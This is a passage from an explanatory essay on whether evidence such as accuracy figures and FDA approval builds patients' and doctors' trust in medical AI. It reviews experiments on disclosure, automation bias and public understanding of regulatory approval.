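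How the doctor uses the AI can reverse the effect. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked people in Germany to imagine four eye consultations, one of which was screening for diabetic retinopathy. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the retinal images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. A second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output alongside the images or only after making her own assessment. Participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions from 1 to 7.

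| How the doctor used AI | First experiment (489 people) | Second experiment (570 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.28 | 5.17 |
| AI highlights features, seen alongside the images | 5.37 | 5.51 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen alongside the images | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| AI highlights features, seen after the doctor's assessment | Not tested | 5.54 |
| AI suggests a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's assessment | Not tested | 5.35 |

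Trust fell when the AI suggested a diagnosis while the doctor was still forming her own, but recovered when she made up her mind first. AI that only highlighted features did not lower trust in the first experiment, and in the second it raised trust above the level for a doctor without AI. Many participants wrote that they worried doctors would rely too much on the AI and repeat its mistakes. One wrote that if the AI had been properly tested, the main concern would be how the doctor applied it.

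That comment fits a limit on what proof can do. A trial can show that software is accurate, but not that a patient's own doctor will think for herself. Patients get some assurance of that when the doctor looks at the case before the AI's result, but this uses some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

These differences were modest, and people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did. In the first experiment, it barely changed. Every consultation ended with a worrying finding that called for action, so people may have followed the advice to be on the safe side. Schaffernak and colleagues think the effect might have been larger if the result had been reassuring. A patient told that her retinas are healthy has no such reason to follow the advice, and she has to trust the result enough to do nothing for a year.

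The participants were mostly students with jobs, with an average age of about 25, so few were at the age when retinopathy and glaucoma are common. The researchers also excluded about 15% of people in the first experiment and 22% in the second because they misremembered how the doctor had used AI. The main results on trust were similar when these people were included. But if that many participants miss this detail in a text they have just read, many patients will miss it in a consultation.

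Patients sound more relaxed about AI when they discuss their own doctors. In the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor would not change if the doctor used AI, and some saw it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up with new technology. A long relationship with the doctor contributed to this trust. The doctors in the experiments were strangers, and participants knew almost nothing about them except that they used AI, so the mention of AI had more influence than it would have on a patient who had seen the same doctor for ten years.

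Surveys of hospital patients also look more favorable. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* covers 13,806 patients in 43 countries, of whom 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care and 71.4% preferred facilities that use it. The survey included no randomized experiment, and people may associate AI with better equipment in a hospital but with less attention from a doctor.

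The three disclosure experiments show that merely telling people AI was used can lower their trust. None of them varied whether the AI had passed a trial or a regulator's review, so we don't know whether adding that the FDA has approved it would restore that trust. This is a serious gap, because hospitals that tell patients about AI will have to decide how much to say about the evidence.

### What imaginary choices leave out

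These experiments gave participants information that patients rarely get in practice, such as how an AI's accuracy compares with a specialist's or whether the tool has FDA authorization. The measured effects are therefore closer to the largest that accuracy and approval could have if patients learned about them and paid attention. Bracic and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on patients knowing both that AI is involved and what its features are.

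The experiments also made accuracy figures unusually easy to believe, because participants had no need to ask who had measured accuracy or paid for the study. In practice the figures often come from the company selling the tool, and outside review is useful largely because it makes them credible. Like the experiments on hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines, these therefore probably understate the value of approval compared with accuracy.

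In the experiments, though, approval is one of only a few facts people see, so it is more prominent than it is in a clinic. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Choices between AI tools are also weak evidence of whether people would accept AI at all. In the rash experiment, a participant who disliked both visits still had to pick one, so approval could have swayed her choice between two AI visits that she would have refused in real life. The choice between Med-X and Dr. Williams avoids this problem. Slightly more participants chose Dr. Williams than the AI, even though half of all participants had heard that the AI was more accurate.

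Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices. That figure is for the method in general, which should be most accurate for familiar decisions. People filling in an online survey are not in the position of a frightened patient waiting to hear whether she has leukemia. Robertson and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to predict what they would do in unfamiliar and emotional situations, and they suspect that real patients would be even more open to their doctor's influence.

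Trust also builds over time, as it did for the patients in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, and a single survey can't measure that change.

The best test of whether proof builds trust would measure patients' trust in a real tool before and after its validation results came out, alongside a similar group who did not hear the results. None of these experiments did this, and it is hard to find a study that has. Suzuki, Tamori and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Changes in the acceptance of artificial intelligence in medicine*, giving physicians and members of the public in Japan the same questionnaire in 2018 and 2025. But they were studying whether willingness to receive AI-led care had grown along with familiarity, and did not tie the surveys to any test result. The pandemic and the arrival of chatbots also fell between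 the two surveys, so a change in people's answers could not be attributed to evidence.

Zhu and colleagues defend using imaginary devices partly on ethical grounds, because testing different labels on a real device would mean giving some patients false accuracy figures. Researchers could instead vary how much accurate information patients receive about a real device. A clinic that uses IDx-DR could tell a random half of its patients with diabetes that the software caught 87% of cases in a trial and that the FDA reviewed the results, and give the other half its usual explanation. It could then record how many in each group agreed to the exam, how many with a positive result went to the eye specialist, and how many with a negative result came back a year later.

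## When trust and evidence do not match

In the experiments on imaginary tools, people trusted AI more when they read that it was accurate or that the FDA had approved it. This trust helps patients only if the tool deserves it. People can trust wrong advice or think a seal of approval means more than it does. Others disregard the seal even when the product has earned it.

### Patients who trust inaccurate advice

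*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that used 150 questions people had posted on HealthTap, a website where registered physicians reply. The researchers had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They recruited three groups of about 100 adults online. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn from 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones.

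The first group had to say whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and did no better than guessing. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| Answer written by | People who called it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
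| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and the small differences in whether they would follow the advice could be due to chance. The third group read that the answers came from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor assisted by AI. The stated source mostly made no difference, although people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

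The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks because the doctors' answers were short forum replies, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. The low-accuracy group also included answers that most of the physicians had marked "maybe," so some were doubtful rather than wrong. Today's chatbots make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a patient to spot.

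Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured decisions instead of opinions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 adults without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI that got ten right and two wrong. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and how confident it was, and some people also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

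| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the photograph | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. It still gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with no explanation, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong, so it would help on balance with any tool that is right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold assumes that people would respond the same way to a less accurate tool and that a missed melanoma is no worse than a false alarm.

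People who can't judge individual answers therefore gain from following an accurate tool and lose from following a poor one. They can't tell which kind they have, so they have good reason to want someone else to test it. The need is greatest for the people who know least. People who never overcame the AI's errors had judged about 66% of the photographs correctly without help, compared with 73% for everyone else.

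### Doctors who follow wrong answers

Doctors can check an AI's answer against what they know, but this gives them limited protection from its errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

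The first ten mammograms worked like a small validation study. The tool was later right 70% of the time, and a tool with that accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The radiologists therefore had some reason to think it was better than that, but they wrongly assumed it would stay that accurate. A hospital makes the same assumption if it tests a tool once and never checks it again.

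Warnings and training don't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those given suggestions with serious errors inserted scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

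In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, researchers asked physicians to treat imaginary patients with a drug that worked. An AI system had wrongly classed some patients as highly sensitive to the drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective in them. Physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability made no difference, although the researchers had expected this behavior mainly from those who thought it was reliable. If that is typical, changing what doctors believe about a tool may not change how they use it.

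Xu and colleagues found, more reassuringly, that wrong AI predictions barely affected the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians on the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps.

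Physicians also sometimes agree with a wrong AI because they would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians using the AI reached the same wrong diagnosis as the AI in 56.9% of the cases where it erred, compared with 40.4% for physicians without it. The difference was not statistically significant.

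The AI in these experiments also makes errors far more often than a good tool would. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists did worse with AI in 32 readings, and in 12 of those they had adopted its mistake. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 37 percentage points when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

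| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Extra mistakes per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 30% | 11 |
| 2.3% | Fewer than 1 |

The calculation leaves out the mistakes that AI helps doctors avoid. It may also make the better tool look safer than it is, because doctors might check less carefully when errors are rare. Even so, it is a strong argument for testing, because if doctors are bad at noticing a tool's errors, patients depend mostly on the tool making few of them.

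Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In Shekar and colleagues' study, six physicians who didn't know who had written each answer rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally. Three others who did know rated the AI's answers lower, although some of that difference could be because those three had stricter standards.

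### Telling doctors how accurate a tool is

Researchers have rarely tested whether doctors use a tool better when they know how accurate it is. Trials that varied whether doctors knew the FDA had authorized the tool are even harder to find.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, next to each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a colored traffic light based on the average judgment of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other group, with a plausible range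 from 1.4 to 13.9.

The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, but the traffic light probably mattered more because it pointed to particular recommendations. The benchmark figure could not help a doctor find the three bad recommendations, and ChatGPT was wrong far more often in this trial than a good benchmark score would suggest. The traffic light would miss any mistake that the other models shared with ChatGPT, so it would need testing too.

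The wording of an accuracy figure may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students imagined that they were clinicians looking for an invented disease in tissue samples with help from AI. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, others that it was correct 80% of the time, and the rest read neither. Reading the error rate made students less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A company that publishes only its AI's success rate may therefore protect users less than one that publishes the error rate, although both figures give the same information. The result may not apply to doctors, who may be used to converting one figure into the other.

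Some doctors use such figures well. One doctor interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* wanted "the same standards applied to it as any investigation." Another learned at a briefing that the program had high sensitivity and rightly felt reassured that a film it reported as normal was probably normal. Doctors also gained confidence when the AI agreed with their own readings. This is a poorer test, because the AI is most useful when it is right and the doctor is wrong.

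Attaching sources to each answer can both help and mislead doctors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) tested CORA, a language-model assistant that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its citations and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what physicians did when they disagreed with CORA and either they or CORA was right.

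| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor corrected the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Giving weight to the citations was sensible, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question thought a citation supported its answer, compared with 66% otherwise. But in the 23 cases where CORA was wrong and seemed to have support, doctors gave up a correct answer 15 times. These numbers are small, and doctors who had already accepted an answer may have read its citations more generously.

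When a medical AI tool gives a confident answer and cites a respected guideline, a doctor may find it hard to distinguish the citation's support for that one answer from trial evidence of how often the tool is right.

### What people think approval means

The physicians Schwartz and Woloshin ran the best-known study of how people understand approval. Their randomized trial, conducted online with about 3,000 participants, concerned drugs. Henry (2011) reports in *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions* that 39% of participants believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong, because the agency weighs a drug's benefits against its risks and can approve a drug with a modest benefit.

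Participants then chose between two cholesterol drugs, one known to prevent heart attacks and the other known only to lower cholesterol, and between a new heartburn drug and an older one with a longer safety record. Some first read a short explanation of what approval leaves uncertain. Of these, 71% chose the cholesterol drug that prevented heart attacks, compared with 59% of people who read no explanation, and 53% chose the older heartburn drug, compared with 34%.

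Versions that only gave the facts worked as well as versions that told people what to do, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. The choices were hypothetical, as Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes, and people might pay less attention to a paragraph about uncertainty when their own doctor has already recommended the drug. Schwartz and Woloshin wanted the FDA to explain better what it does and does not know about how well drugs work.

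The cholesterol choice closely resembles the choice between AI tools. Software that detects more disease, like a drug that lowers cholesterol, should help patients but may not. A patient who believes the FDA approves only extremely effective products would assume that somebody had checked whether the product helps patients.

The word "approved" causes a second misunderstanding. Surveys and experiments usually ask about AI that the FDA has approved, as Bracic and colleagues did when they had participants choose between visits for a rash, but most authorized AI devices have only been cleared. Approval added 11 points in that experiment, and that increase reflects what participants thought approval involved. If many of them imagined a drug-style trial, the figure overstates how much people would trust clearance if they understood it.

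Few studies, if any, seem to have explained clearance to people and measured the effect on their trust. An explanation for a typical cleared tool could be as short as the ones Schwartz and Woloshin used: "The FDA found this software comparable to a product already on sale. The company tested it on stored scans. Nobody has studied whether it improves patients' health." Many patients would probably trust the tool less after reading this, so companies have little reason to volunteer it.

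### Approval from an agency people doubt

A seal of approval can also fail to build trust because people don't care about it or don't believe it. Carmona Clavijo (2026), in *Public Expectations for Food and Drug Administration Approval*, analyzed a 2023 survey in which 982 US adults imagined having diabetes and a doctor who used AI to find retinopathy. When asked how true it was for them that FDA approval of the tool was important, 67% answered "fairly true" or "very true."

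That figure describes the people who answered, not the whole country. The survey deliberately included extra Black and Hispanic participants, and 55% of respondents were Democrats or leaned that way. The differences between groups are more informative. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of calling approval important were 57% lower for Republicans than for Democrats, 50% lower for Black than for white respondents, and 43% lower for Hispanic than for white respondents. For example, if 75% of Democrats considered approval important, about 56% of otherwise similar Republicans would.

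The survey had no question about why people considered approval unimportant. Some may have doubted the FDA, while others may have trusted their doctor's judgment or decided against AI regardless of FDA approval. Only the first group would be an example of people distrusting the approval itself.

People who were more comfortable with the tool were more likely to call approval important, the opposite of what Carmona Clavijo expected. The odds rose by 44% with each step up the four-point comfort scale. People who were comfortable with hospitals or private companies developing the tool also valued approval more, as did those who trusted organizations to use their health data responsibly. Carmona Clavijo suggests that even people at ease with AI may treat approval as a sign that a tool is safe and effective.

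Another possibility is that some people trust institutions in general, including hospitals, technology companies and the FDA, while others distrust them all. This would fit Nong and Platt's finding that people who trusted their health system also trusted it with AI. Some of the link may also come from the questionnaire, because every statement was worded positively and people who tend to agree with statements would have agreed with most of them. If general trust is the main explanation, approval mostly reassures people who were already fairly comfortable and has the least effect on the people advocates of proof most want to persuade.

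Confidence in the FDA has weakened since the start of the pandemic. KFF's *Health Information and Trust Polling Dashboard* (updated July 2026) shows that about half of US adults trust the agency to provide reliable health information, while a large majority trust their own doctor. Four in ten or fewer are confident that the FDA can act without interference from outside interests, and fewer than half are confident that government health agencies base their decisions on science.

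The political differences may have changed since the 2023 survey. KFF now finds that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trust the FDA or the CDC for health information. Democrats' trust in the CDC fell after President Trump's reelection and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation as health secretary, and the same may have happened with the FDA. If so, trust in an AI tool's seal could change with elections even if the evidence behind the tool stayed the same.

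Some distrust of the agency may be justified. A person who has good reason to think that politicians or companies influence its decisions should give those decisions less weight. But she should still consider the evidence, because results such as those of the IDx-DR trial are public and outside experts can check them. She would probably have to ask her doctor what the trial shows, though, and the doctor may never have read it.

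### What calibrated trust would ask of people

Advocates of proof can reply that they want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the evidence. This is the strongest version of their position, but achieving that takes more than a seal or an accuracy figure.

An accuracy figure shows how often a tool is wrong, but not which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 70%, and she can't tell which of the tool's answers are wrong. If she tries to match her trust to the tool's accuracy by following it in a random 90% of cases and using her own judgment in the rest, she will be right 88% of the time, which is worse than always following the tool. To beat 90%, she needs some sign that a particular answer is doubtful, such as a symptom missing from the software's input.

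Explanations should help clinicians judge when to trust AI, but often don't. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, as calibration requires. But clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Junior doctors, who stand to gain more from AI's help, tended to trust it more than experienced doctors did. Trust may therefore be roughly right for each group but still wrong for individual doctors and cases.

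Changing how doctors work with the tool may help more than explaining it. Doctors could make their own diagnosis before looking at the AI's, which also kept patients' trust in the German experiments on eye consultations. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a version in which the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. In Xu and colleagues' study, showing physicians the AI's answer and a written explanation first raised the share who never overcame its errors by 19 percentage points. However, the order made no difference to final accuracy, so the benefit is still uncertain.

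According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu wants health chatbots to tell users when they should not rely heavily on an answer. Doctors need such warnings too. The warnings must be accurate, because patients would learn to ignore constant warnings, and too few would make the chatbot's worst errors look safe.

Labels have to explain what errors mean in practice. Several of the patients Yoo and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what would happen after a false alarm or a missed case. A few trusted a tool more because its makers had tested it on many people. A large test makes the accuracy figure more precise, but it doesn't show that the people tested resembled the patient reading the label. External validation bears on that question, yet Zhu and colleagues' participants hardly responded to it. A label that only mentions external validation will probably not bring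 anyone's trust in line with the evidence.

People also need to know how many errors to expect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, includes studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a tool make mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range. If retinal software catches 87% of cases, a clinic with 20 diseased patients should expect it to miss two or three, and has only a 6% chance of seeing no misses. A doctor who knew this would not abandon the software after one missed case, but would have reason to worry after eight.

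A patient who gets a negative result from IDx-DR has much less to decide, and she doesn't need to know the software's exact sensitivity. Her result is very likely to be right, so it is reasonable for her to go home. But it covers only one eye disease and only the next year, so she shouldn't rely on it for anything more. If her sight changes, she should see an eye doctor without waiting for the next photograph, and the clinic can tell her so in one sentence when it gives her the result.
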